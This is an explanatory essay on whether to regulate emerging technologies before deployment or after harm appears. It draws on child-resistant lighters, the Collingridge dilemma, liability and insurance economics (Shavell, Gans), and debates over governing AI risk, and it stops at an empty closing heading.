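# Regulating emerging technologies after harm or shaping their design before deployment

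## What it means to shape a technology before it is deployed

Societies regulate emerging technologies to limit their harms and steer them towards uses they value. This regulation applies to drugs, cars, chemicals, weapons and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). A government can wait until a technology is in use and respond to any harm with damages, restrictions or a ban. It can also try to influence what the technology does while its makers are still developing it. Lawyers and economists call action before an event *ex ante* and action after it *ex post*. For technology, *ex ante* means before deployment or before any harm, and *ex post* means after people are using the product and harm has appeared. Most countries use both approaches, often for the same product.

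The disposable cigarette lighter is a useful example because nearly every tool of regulation has been applied to it. A *functional feature* is something a technology can or cannot do because of how it is built. One such feature is that a small child cannot light the lighter, typically because an extra switch, lever or button makes the flame harder to produce. US law has required this feature since 1994. The regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), defined it by its result and let manufacturers choose the mechanism. At least 85% of the children in a test must fail to work the lighter, according to CPSC's *§ 1210.5 Findings* (2012). The children, all under 52 months old, receive a stand-in that gives off a signal instead of a flame. The design passes if ten or fewer of the first hundred children succeed and fails if nineteen or more do. If the result is in between, another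 hundred children are tested, and the design fails if 31 or more of the 200 succeed.

*Deployment* is the release of a technology for use outside the organisation that developed it. A new lighter model is deployed when its maker ships it to shops, after the child test.

*External harm* falls on people other than a technology's makers and users, so the market price leaves it out. In October 1985, a three-year-old boy in Pennsylvania took a BIC lighter from his stepfather's pocket while the household slept and set fire to the bedding of eleven-month-old Zachary Griggs, who was seriously injured. Zachary had neither bought nor used the lighter, but the stepfather was his father, so the household that owned it bore part of the loss. A fire that spreads through an apartment building is a clearer example of external harm. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that fires children start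 with lighters cost the public about $385 million a year in 1990 dollars, and it expected its child-resistance standard to add about 20 cents to the average price of a lighter. A smoker who lives alone has little reason to pay the extra 20 cents, and the Commission doubted that most firms would make their lighters child-resistant voluntarily.

The Griggs family's lawsuit was a plain example of ex post action. In *Griggs v. BIC Corp* (1992), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected their claim under strict liability, the doctrine that makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of fault, but revived their negligence claim, which alleged that BIC had failed to take reasonable care. In *Kathleen Price v. BIC Corporation* (1999), a New Hampshire case about another child severely burned in a fire started by a three-year-old brother, the guardian argued that BIC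 had left out child-resistant features that were already available, but the jury found for the company.

### Where a society can act

Public influence can enter at several points in the life of a product. The earliest is research funding, when the product may not exist yet and funders are choosing between lines of work. At the design stage, a government can impose a *design requirement*, a rule that products must have, or must lack, a stated functional feature. Under *pre-market approval*, a firm may not sell a product until an authority has judged the evidence on it, as with new medicines. Under a lighter approach, makers have their designs tested at a qualified laboratory and then certify for themselves that they meet the standard set by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

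Rules of use apply after release and govern who may operate a product and how, as driving licences and speed limits do for cars. Lighters had only a weaker measure, a warning on the package to keep them away from children, which Zachary's mother had seen. *Liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, comes last.

This order follows a single product from laboratory to courtroom, not the order in which societies adopt the rules, and confusing the two causes much trouble in arguments about regulation. Lighters had been replacing matches in American homes since the 1960s. The push for a child-resistant design began about two decades later with Diane Denton, a nurse at a Louisville hospital who had seen the distress of parents whose children had burned themselves. The Christian Science Monitor's *Petition sparks drive to require child-proof cigarette lighters* (1988) reported that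 three years after receiving her petition, the Consumer Product Safety Commission had only just given notice that it would write a rule. Its staff had built their evidence from scratch, investigating 277 fires, because they expected the industry to challenge a thinner record in court. Most of the industry resisted, and a consultancy working for it blamed many of the fires on poor parental supervision. The Commission voted for the standard in 1993, when children under five were starting more than 5,000 house fires a year with lighters and about 150 people a year were dying in them.

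The same rule was therefore ex ante for each lighter that left a factory after 1994 and ex post for lighters as a technology. "Ex ante" describes a rule's timing relative to harm, not its type, so a statute that dictates design may still be a very late response.

A cigarette with bands of less porous paper tends to go out when nobody is drawing on it, which makes it less likely to set fire to a mattress. American legislators first tried to require such cigarettes in 1974, but the first law took effect only in 2004, in New York State, according to *Impact of reduced ignition propensity cigarette regulation on consumer smoking behavior*. All fifty states had one by 2011, according to *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths*. Drug approval rules have a similar history. The United States tightened its requirements for drug trials after the drug thalidomide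 left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities, as Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) note in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?*. Congress wrote the stricter rule after a disaster, but each later medicine has had to go through its trials before sale.

### Why features matter politically

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that a feature's design often does more than make a product better or worse at its job, and so concerns more people than engineers and customers. He wrote that the design or arrangement of a device can become "a way of settling an issue in a particular community". The best-known example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. In Winner's account, which relies on Robert Caro's biography of the builder Robert Moses, Moses had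 some two hundred overpasses built too low for twelve-foot buses to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from roads that led to the public park at Jones Beach. Later writers have disputed the story, but Winner's argument does not depend on it.

Winner's better example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onwards. It saved growers roughly five to seven dollars a ton compared with hand-picking, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use one profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Nobody planned these effects, but farmworkers and their allies sued the university for spending public money on research that benefited a few private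 interests. The university replied that their argument would rule out all research with any practical use. The dispute was about research funding, the earliest point of intervention, but the plaintiffs raised it after the effects had occurred.

Neglect can have the same result. Disabled Americans pointed out in the 1970s that ordinary buses, pavements and plumbing shut them out of public life, though hardly anyone had intended this. Winner used such cases to distinguish two kinds of political choice about a technology. Some are "yes or no" choices, such as whether to build a reactor or allow a pesticide. Others concern specific features after the decision to go ahead, and these get less attention even when they matter as much. Electronic sorters added later to the tomato harvester, for instance, shifted wealth and power in California farming again.

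Lawyers reached a similar view through the internet. Joel Reidenberg argued in 1998 that the design of networks imposes rules on their users much as governments do (recounted in Katyal 2022, *Lex Reformatica*). Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous. In *Cyberspace's Constitution* (2000), he listed "architecture", the way a space is designed, alongside law, social norms and markets as something that regulates behaviour. The internet's basic protocols carry data without identifying the sender or the content. This made censorship hard and also made it hard for the German government to act against Nazi speech, though no legislature had voted for either result.

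The magazine essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* shows how one design feature can affect privacy by comparing two identification systems for a website that must admit only adults. One lets visitors prove that they are over 18 without revealing anything else. The other works like a single card that discloses name, address, age and citizenship whenever its holder needs to prove any one of them. Both can verify age, but only the first protects privacy. Lessig expected programmers to build in privacy only if customers or the law gave them a reason to. On this view, if the government stays out, whoever writes the code chooses which values it protects.

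It does not follow that governments should act early. Lessig thought it "proper to let the market develop first" and then to test its products against constitutional values. Katyal, looking back on two decades of light regulation, prefers remedies ex ante. Both accept that design regulates conduct, and they part over timing. (They could also part over which values a design should serve, a separate quarrel.)

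An obvious objection to Winner and Lessig is that people use the things they buy for purposes the designer never considered, alter them, or switch to something else. The lighter is evidence for this too. According to CPSC's *Child-Resistant Lighters Protect Young Children*, people frequently use lighters for purposes other than smoking. When CPSC extended its standard to multi-purpose lighters, it required a child-resistant mechanism that is not easy to deactivate, presumably because it expected adults to try. In its official findings on the original standard, CPSC also conceded that some smokers, annoyed by a stiffer lighter, might go back to matches.

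The objection limits the claim more than it refutes it, because design features constrain people to very different degrees. The textbook chapter *Technology in Society* sorts the influence of technologies on their users into guidance, persuasion and coercion. A printed warning can at most persuade, while a bridge with nine feet of clearance stops a twelve-foot bus however the driver interprets it. The child-resistant lighter falls between the two. It works largely because toddlers, whom it is meant to stop, lack the skill to defeat it, and adults, who have the skill, are not the main danger. A design constrains people only until somebody with the means and a motive changes it, and software is even less binding than the lighter. Lessig stressed that "the code is not fixed", and that companies were already adding identification to protocols that had none.

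### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard reason to doubt early action, even if features matter and are easiest to change before release, comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that while a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This is called the Collingridge dilemma, and it combines two separate problems, a lack of knowledge and a lack of power.

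Research alone cannot fill every gap in a designer's knowledge. Collingridge held that nobody can foresee a technology's development in any detail, because it depends on too many unknown factors. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that this is partly because young technologies are still changing, and their effects appear only as firms turn them into products and sell them widely, and as people and institutions adjust to them. On that account, some of the relevant facts do not yet exist when the designer is at work. The same article argues that some effects can still be predicted. For example, known chemistry still applies to the exhaust of an engine that burns fuel in a new way.

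The lack of power comes from *entrenchment*, the growing cost of changing a technology as investments, habits and other systems come to depend on it. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. Some of the cost is physical, as with roads and power stations, and some is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the political cost tends to grow because an innovation's benefits are usually immediate and go to identifiable people, who organise to keep them, while its harms are delayed and spread across the public.

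Distinguishing the two problems matters because the remedy for one may do nothing for the other. In 1988, the danger of lighters and a way to reduce it were already known. The Commission had estimated that child-play fires with lighters killed 180 people in 1985 alone, and inventors were already offering child-resistant models. The lighter was also physically easy to change, since it needed only an added lever or button. But for most of a decade, Denton and her allies lacked the power to make manufacturers add one. The thirty years between the first attempt at a cigarette law and the first success look similar. Better forecasting would have helped little in either case.

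Liebert and Schmidt also question the view of control behind the dilemma, in which an outside authority observes a technology, predicts its course and then steers it. This view is vague about where "early" ends and "late" begins. Researchers and engineers make choices throughout development, and they can choose differently without waiting for government action. Collingridge did not consider the dilemma hopeless either, and recommended technologies that people can still correct after discovering mistakes.

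Writers on AI have adopted the dilemma almost unchanged. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) restates it as a choice between acting early, which is easy but uncertain, and waiting, which makes the risks clearer but harder to deal with. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change, and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. The pacing problem is separate, because even a legislature that kept pace would not know the effects of a product that nobody had used.

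Law and scholarship offer four answers to the dilemma. The first is to accept early ignorance and act after harm appears, when there is something definite to act on. The second is to require approval before release, which makes the firm that wants to sell the technology responsible for producing knowledge about it. The third is to shape development itself while the technology is still easy to change, either by building social aims into its design or by using money and prices to steer research. The fourth is to keep technologies correctable, so that people still have the power to act on what they learn late.

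## The case for acting after harm appears

People who prefer to regulate late usually accept that new technologies can cause harm. But they think that officials know least about a product before anyone has used it, that early restrictions do damage nobody counts, and that most mistakes are easier to correct than to prevent. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, call "technology first, then regulation" the received wisdom of Western technology policy, with a few exceptions such as nuclear technology and human cloning.

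### How the prospect of damages changes a design

Defenders of acting after harm expect it to prevent injuries as well as compensate for them, because a company that must pay for harm has a financial reason to reduce it. Suppose a company sells a million lighters a year, and children playing with them start fires that do $600,000 of harm. A stiffer switch would cost 20 cents a lighter, or $200,000 a year, and would prevent two-thirds of that harm. If the company never pays for fires, the switch only adds to its expenses. If courts make it pay for every fire, it pays $600,000 a year without the switch and $400,000 with it, half for the switches and half for the fires that still happen. The company therefore fits the switch, even if no official knows that such a switch exists. If an engineer finds an equally good mechanism for ten cents, the company can use it at once. If the only available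 mechanism cost a dollar, the company would leave it out and pay for the fires, which in money terms is also cheaper for society.

That calculation assumes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Under negligence, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known American test in 1947, under which a precaution is reasonable when it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The company in the example fits the switch under either doctrine. But under negligence an outsider, the judge or jury, does assess whether the design was good enough, though with the facts of an actual accident at hand. Under strict liability, the company still pays $200,000 for the remaining fires, which adds another 20 cents to the cost of each lighter, and people buy fewer lighters at the higher price.

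This argument assumes that victims sue, courts can trace the harm and firms can pay. The actual history of lighters offers it weak support, since regulators had to step in despite lawsuits like the Griggs family's.

Liability also has to fall on somebody who can prevent the harm, which is harder to arrange when several firms contribute to a product. Kretschmer and colleagues use the example of an AI camera that reads number plates at a car park. If the country changes its plate layout, the developer should be responsible for updating the system. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. A chatbot is different because its makers keep retraining it, partly on what users type, and people can deliberately feed it misleading material. Kretschmer and colleagues would make the developer and the company that deploys the chatbot jointly liable for the resulting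 harm, so that neither can leave the problem to the other.

They prefer this to detailed rules because firms can satisfy a rule on paper without making anything safer. A rule can also be impossible to meet. The draft of the EU's AI Act that they examined required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and they argue that these criteria make little sense in statistics. They propose replacing the Act's elaborate duties for high-risk systems with a joint obligation to correct unlawful outputs quickly. They would still let societies prohibit some systems in advance.

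### Dispersed knowledge and permissionless innovation

The liability argument assumes that a firm knows its own product better than the government does. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued much more broadly in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that most of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances of time and place. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and no central planner could collect it. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone gathering it.

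Hayek argued that central planners can't gather the dispersed knowledge needed to allocate goods such as wheat and steel. His argument should apply even more strongly to inventions, because people put them to uses the designer never considered. A follower of Hayek would let people try those uses for that reason.

Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, apply the same reasoning to safety. They follow the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that safety "results from a process of discovery", which means trying things and watching for trouble. They also question risk estimates made in advance. For dioxins and furans, two groups of toxic chemicals, estimates based on the same experiments can differ 1,600-fold depending on the analyst's assumptions. The risks of new materials are even harder to estimate, because models that predict the toxicity of common chemicals from their structure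 fail for most nanomaterials, whose effects also depend on size and surface.

In *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, the legal scholar Daniel Gervais (2010) worries less about bad estimates than about rules that prevent valuable developments. He calls technologies "inchoate" when they are far from finished and tend to set off new chains of development. Because a rule may stop one of these chains before it leads to something valuable, he thinks regulators should hold back more than they would elsewhere. However, he also thinks the best framework for such technologies, and possibly the only coherent one, is the precautionary principle, the idea that society should restrict an uncertain technology until someone has shown it to be safe enough. A person can therefore accept nearly all of the argument from ignorance without concluding that waiting is always right.

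Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that the law should allow experiments with new technologies and business models by default. In his view, anyone who wants to stop an experiment should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society can deal with lesser problems if they arise. His model was the commercial internet of the 1990s, which American policymakers largely left alone.

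Thierer's case rests largely on the unseen harm of keeping new technology off the market. People injured by a new device can be identified and may appear on television, but the people a banned device would have helped never find out. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made the general point in 1850 that people judge a policy by its visible effects and overlook the rest. Officials lean towards refusal because they can expect blame for permitting a harmful product but none for blocking a useful one. Thierer concludes that policy designed around worst-case outcomes prevents the best outcomes.

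Marchant makes a similar complaint in *Lessons for New Technologies*, where he argues that regulators, sensational reporting and activist campaigns have held back the benefits of biotechnology and nanotechnology. Marchant and Stevens think perhaps the deepest flaw in the precautionary principle is that it usually leaves out the risks of doing without a technology. They add that a strict version prevents people from resolving the safety doubts behind it, because if nobody may sell a product, nobody learns whether it is safe or has a reason to invest in finding out.

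A lost benefit is a real loss, and a regulator who ignores it will refuse too much. But the argument does not show how large the loss is. If nobody can foresee the harms of an untried technology, nobody can foresee its benefits either. Some harms also go unseen. People who breathed lead from car exhausts could not tell which of their ailments came from it, and their cases were no more vivid as news than those of patients who miss out on a blocked drug. Thierer settles the matter by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. That is a judgement about who should bear the risk of a mistake, and the facts about unseen losses do not decide it.

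Permissionless innovation is also in tension with liability. A 1996 US law shields internet services from many lawsuits by not treating them as the publishers of what their users post. Kretschmer and colleagues explain that lawmakers at the time saw publisher-like liability as a barrier to innovation, and Thierer and many of his allies admire the law for that reason. Yet immunity removes the threat of damages that was supposed to make firms careful. Someone who wants firms to have both freedom before release and immunity afterward therefore cannot cite the lighter company in support.

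### Two paths whose harms are unknown

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models the case for late action mathematically. The model contains no data, but it makes the argument's assumptions explicit, and some of its results are surprising.

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, can do the same work. Gans places industries on a line from 0 to 1 according to which technology suits them. An industry at position *i* has a productivity of 1 − *i* with A and *i* with B, and its output is its productivity multiplied by the technology's quality. Research takes place in two rounds. In each round, a fixed number of scientists divide themselves between A and B, and a success raises that technology's quality by one step of size Δ. Having more scientists work on a technology makes success more likely, with diminishing returns.

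Each technology may also harm outsiders. The chance of harm is μ, which is at most one half, and the size of the harm is δ, which Gans scales by the same productivity figure as the benefit. Nobody learns whether a technology is harmful until industries use it. If many industries use it in the first round without incident, the estimated chance of harm falls.

Gans concentrates on cases where δ lies between Δ and 2Δ. Suppose each step of quality (Δ) is worth 10 and the harm (δ) is 15; these numbers are illustrative and not his. A harmful technology that has improved once is worth 10 but does 15 in harm, so society would be better off without it. After a second improvement it is worth 20 and the harm is still 15, so society gains by using it.

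This is why more research on the harmful technology can be the best choice. Suppose that only A improved in the first round, that industries adopted it, and that it proved harmful. Improving A again would bring its net value to 5. Improving B for the first time would yield 10, minus its expected harm. If B has an even chance of being harmful, its expected harm is 7.5 and its net value is 2.5. Success with A is then worth twice as much, so the best plan assigns more than half of the scientists to A, even though it has already done harm. If B's chance of being harmful is only one in five, its net value is 7 and the best plan assigns most of the scientists to B. Success with either technology is equally valuable when B's chance of being harmful is (δ − Δ)/δ, which is one in three with these numbers.

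Gans calls this doubling down. It goes against the common advice to spread research across alternatives when one technology looks dangerous. If both technologies improved in the first round and only one proved harmful, however, the best plan favours the other. Some scientists would still work on the harmful technology, because the industries it suits best would gain little from the alternative.

Gans then compares four things a government could do at the start of the second round. The government acts only against a technology that has proved harmful. The table shows what happens when A has proved harmful and B is still uncertain.

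| Instrument | Use of A | Research in the second round | Ranking in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on research into A | Continues, though A does more harm than good | All on B | Always worse than a ban on adoption |
| Ban on adopting A | None | All on B, since improving A earns nothing | Never better than the tax |
| Tax on A equal to its harm | Only if A improves | Can continue on both, but with too little on A | At least as good as a ban on adoption |
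| Liability for harm from A or B | Only if A improves | Can continue on both, closer to the best division | At least as good as the tax |

The research ban ranks last because it leaves A on the market in its existing form, with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 15, and stops the research that is the only way to make the benefit exceed the harm. A ban on adoption at least ends the harm, and B is equally likely to improve under either ban because both send every scientist to B.

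The tax does better because it leaves a way back. At a charge of 15 nobody buys the existing A, just as under a ban, but scientists know that they could sell a version worth 20. The difference is greatest when both technologies have proved harmful. A ban on adopting either then leaves society with nothing, whereas under the tax one or both may improve enough to be worth using. (A government that had banned A would want to lift the ban if somebody improved it anyway. Gans assumes that it keeps its word.)

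The tax has its own flaw. It falls only on A, whose harm is proven, so it gives firms no reason to account for the harm B might cause. Liability corrects this because firms that use B know they may have to pay for that harm later. Suppose each technology began with an even chance of being harmful, half the industries have used B without incident, and both technologies then improve a second time. The chance that B is harmful has now fallen to one in three. By Gans's formulas, a fifth of industries use A under the tax and a quarter do under liability, which is the best share.

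Even in the model, liability can be less than the harm. Gans caps each payment at the value the technology creates, so if a version of B is worth 10 and does 15 of harm, its users and suppliers pay at most 10.

### What the ranking depends on

Liability beats the tax in this model because only the tax is delayed until harm is proved. Gans also shows that a tax on *expected* harm, which the government would charge on both technologies whether or not anyone had proved them harmful, would achieve the best outcome by itself, given a particular formula for the returns to research. He sets that tax aside because it might be difficult, practically or politically, to tax a product for harm that nobody has demonstrated. Yet he assumes that courts identify every harm and can charge both the supplier and the user, which he admits is optimistic.

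Gans calls the bans and the tax ex ante because the government imposes them before the second round of research. But all three respond to harm that appeared in the first round, when everyone was free to use both technologies. The model therefore compares ways of reacting to a discovery. It does not test rules that apply before a product reaches anyone, such as the one for lighters, so its ranking is weak evidence against them.

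The result depends on the size of the harm. If δ were above 20 in the example, no achievable improvement could outweigh it, and Gans accepts that this strengthens the case for bans. If δ were below 10, a ban on adoption would never be right. He also assumes that harm stays the same as quality rises. If a better version did proportionately more damage, further research could never make a harmful technology worthwhile, and the reason for doubling down would disappear. For some technologies, this seems at least as plausible as constant harm, since a more capable weapon or hacking tool can usually do more damage.

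The model's most important omission is entrenchment. Firms and scientists can switch between A and B from one round to the next at no cost, so the model leaves out the power half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is established. Gans's own historical examples include both technologies that were replaced and technologies that persisted. Governments moved industry away from leaded petrol and from the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and regulation encouraged research on the substitutes. But petrol cars remained dominant for decades after people knew that they polluted more than electric ones. Light-water nuclear reactors became the standard after the US Navy chose them for submarines, although heavy-water reactors were probably safer. Gans leaves irreversible choices to later work. He also notes that the case for precaution is stronger if laboratory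 research can reveal harm before anyone uses the product.

### Resilience instead of restriction

By Gans's reasoning, late action is weakest against very large harms. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor nevertheless argue for something close to it to address the danger that criminals or hostile states will use AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes resilience as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Marchant and Stevens class both resilience and liability as ex post tools, though they note that resilience often requires advance planning.

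*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, makes the fuller argument. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is unusual enough to justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens firms that did not commit the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers and executive orders. They do not rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification for each of these features, and stronger still if a milder alternative exists.

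Their practical objection is that restricting AI gains little time. Controls on nuclear weapons have been very expensive, and they were enforceable at all partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, since the techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the most capable ones. To gain more time, a government would have to license new models and restrict the free release of others, and it would face the same pressure again with the next powerful digital technology.

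Supporters of acting after harm appears see the US government's attempt to control encryption as a warning. The government limited exports of encryption, proposed that software include a means of access for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

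Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence that resilience can work is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years. Attackers could use these programs too, but defenders had fuller access to their own systems and often benefited more. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was painful. Fifteen-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government help with security might have reduced the damage. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

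The comparison is weaker for biology, because deaths in an epidemic cannot be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup. Here Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the steps between having instructions and having a weapon, such as buying materials, getting access to equipment and acquiring practical skill. They recommend checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would also help against attackers who never used AI, which is a strong point in their favour. But they take effect before any harm, so the dispute with Thompson here is less about timing than about whether controls should apply to AI companies or to laboratory suppliers.

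They want governments to pass laws, spend money and build warning systems before the attacks come. They also support transparency requirements and audits for AI companies, and accept some measures that slow the spread of new capabilities. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on their scale of extraordinary measures, and they think it could give defenders time to prepare if done well.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the same allowance more generally in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they write that slowing change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts". They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want technology to fit existing institutions. In medicine, for example, they accept that clinical trials may hold back new drugs more than a shortage of discoveries does, and ask how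 regulators could make trials faster. Their complaint about resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, echoes Thierer's point about unseen benefits. But Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences against AI's risks, including work on the models themselves, with resilience at the centre because it is the most neglected.

The weak point of the plan is the neglect of resilience. Resilience depends on many agencies, companies and local bodies acting together, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on it underwhelming. A ban on releasing a model needs only one decision by the executive, which helps explain its appeal. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that governments that do not invest in resilience will be forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

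## The case for approval before release

The imaginary lighter company fits a stiffer switch because it expects to pay for every fire. Supporters of earlier control doubt that real firms would have to pay for all the harm they cause. A firm may not have enough money to cover the harm, and its victims may never sue, perhaps because each lost only a little or fell ill decades later. Compensation also cannot reverse a death, and by the time a court rules, people may depend on the technology too heavily to give it up. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning.

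Pre-market approval avoids these problems by making the firm produce evidence before the public is exposed. But it delays good products as well as bad ones, so its supporters have to show when the protection is worth the delay.

### Shavell's four considerations

The standard framework for choosing between liability after harm and safety regulation beforehand comes from the American legal economist Steven Shavell. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) names four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

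Two of these considerations, knowledge and running costs, usually favour liability. As defenders of late action stress, a maker tends to know its product better than an official does, and a regulator who sets one rule for many firms will ask too much of some and too little of others. But an agency may know more when the evidence is scattered among the customers of many firms, as it was with the 277 lighter fires that American regulators investigated. Running costs favour liability because courts act only after somebody has been hurt and complains, whereas an approval authority has to examine every product, including the many that would never have hurt anyone.

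The other two considerations favour regulation. Suppose a chemical plant has a 10% chance of an accident that would do 1,000 of harm, and a precaution costing 40 would cut the chance to 5%. Expected harm would fall from 100 to 50, so the precaution is worth taking. A firm certain to pay for any accident would take it, since it would spend 40 to save 50. But if victims bring successful claims after only 60% of accidents, the precaution would save the firm only 30, and the firm would not take it. In this example, liability gives the firm enough reason to take the precaution only if at least 80% of accidents lead to payment.

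Courts could make up the difference by awarding about 1,667 instead of 1,000 for each accident in the cases that succeed, but this helps only if the firm can pay that much.

Shavell concluded that societies had been broadly sensible to leave the risks that lead to ordinary lawsuits mainly to liability, and to regulate hazards to health or the environment directly. He also allowed for using both, since a regulator can require the precautions it knows about, and the threat of damages can still push a firm to take those only the firm knows about.

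### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay in full for the harm it has caused. Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose the chemical firm owns 500. An accident that does 1,000 of harm costs it only 500, all it has, so the precaution lowers its expected loss from 50 to 25. The precaution costs 40, so the firm skips it, even though it would reduce total expected harm by 50. The firm would need assets of at least 800 for the precaution to pay for itself.

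Once the harm exceeds what the firm owns, any further harm adds nothing to the firm's loss. A firm with assets of 500 would count an accident doing a million in harm as a loss of 500. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes this point about AI in Noema, using the example of a system that kills a million people. Compensation on that scale would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the toll might be even higher.

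Low assets also distort the firm's decision to run the plant at all. Suppose the plant would earn the firm 70. Running it costs society 90 with the precaution (40 for the precaution and 50 in expected harm) and 100 without it. Both costs exceed 70, so the plant should not operate. But because its assets are low, the firm expects to lose only 50 by running the plant without the precaution, so it goes ahead.

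Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. A court would call the firm negligent for omitting a precaution that costs 40 and prevents 50 of harm. If the firm takes the precaution, it owes nothing for any accident that still happens, so it spends 40 to escape its whole expected loss of 50. Under negligence, assets of 400 are enough to make the precaution worthwhile.

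A negligence rule helps less with new technology than it does in this example. A victim has to prove that the firm left out a reasonable precaution, and with an unfamiliar product nobody may yet know which precautions are reasonable. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil counts the need to prove negligence among the main defects of current US law. The rule also does nothing about the plant that should not exist, because its owner spends 40 on precautions, owes nothing further, and keeps 30 of the 70.

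### Compulsory insurance

One reply is to require risky firms to insure themselves, since many will not do so voluntarily. Full cover would bring the chemical firm's costs to at least 90, including the precaution, whereas it expects to lose 50 without insurance. Half of any premium would pay for harm that the firm would not otherwise have to cover. Shavell showed that a firm in this position will buy no insurance if it cares only about its average return, and a cautious firm may not either.

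If the law requires full cover, the outcome depends on whether the insurer can check for the precaution. If it can, it charges 50 with the precaution and 100 without. The firm then spends 40 on the precaution to save 50 on its premium, and a plant that earns only 70 closes. If the insurer cannot check, it has to charge the same premium either way. The firm gains nothing from the precaution and has no assets at risk, so it still skips it. A firm with assets of 900, which would have taken the precaution to protect them, now skips it too.

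| Situation of a firm with assets of 500 | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | 50 | 65 | No |
| Negligence, no insurance | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Compulsory cover, insurer can check | 100 | 90 | Yes |
| Compulsory cover, insurer cannot check | 100 | 140 | No |

Shavell thought insurers could verify equipment more easily than behaviour. They can confirm that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but they may struggle to tell how well the plant trains its operators. AI developers are probably closer to the second case, since much of a model's safety depends on how its makers trained and tested it.

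Insurers also have limits. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on a 1982 list of conditions for insurability, which include that losses occur at random, that insurers can estimate their likelihood and severity, and that the largest possible loss is bounded. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) tests the judgment-proof problem at about $20 billion of damages, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. That sum would pay for a very bad industrial accident but only a small part of the losses from a pandemic.

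For larger losses, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI companies, which would in effect cover one another. It also proposes catastrophe bonds, which pass part of the risk to investors, and a rule that spreads any unpaid liability across the rest of the industry. Members of a mutual are better placed than an outside insurer to judge one another's precautions, but they are also competitors and may be reluctant to let each other inspect their laboratories.

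Compulsory insurance is already partly a form of approval before release. A firm that may not operate without a policy needs permission in advance, from an insurer instead of an agency.

Shavell's other remedies have similar gaps. Requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets would shut out some that could easily pay for the harm they cause on average. A chemical plant might do several million dollars of damage in the worst case but only $100,000 in expectation, and many firms could pay the $100,000 but not the millions. Imprisonment can deter people who have too few assets to be deterred by liability, but it is expensive for society. Direct regulation works regardless of a firm's assets, provided the regulator knows which precautions to require. However, the firm still pays too little for the accidents that happen despite those precautions.

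### Punitive damages for near misses

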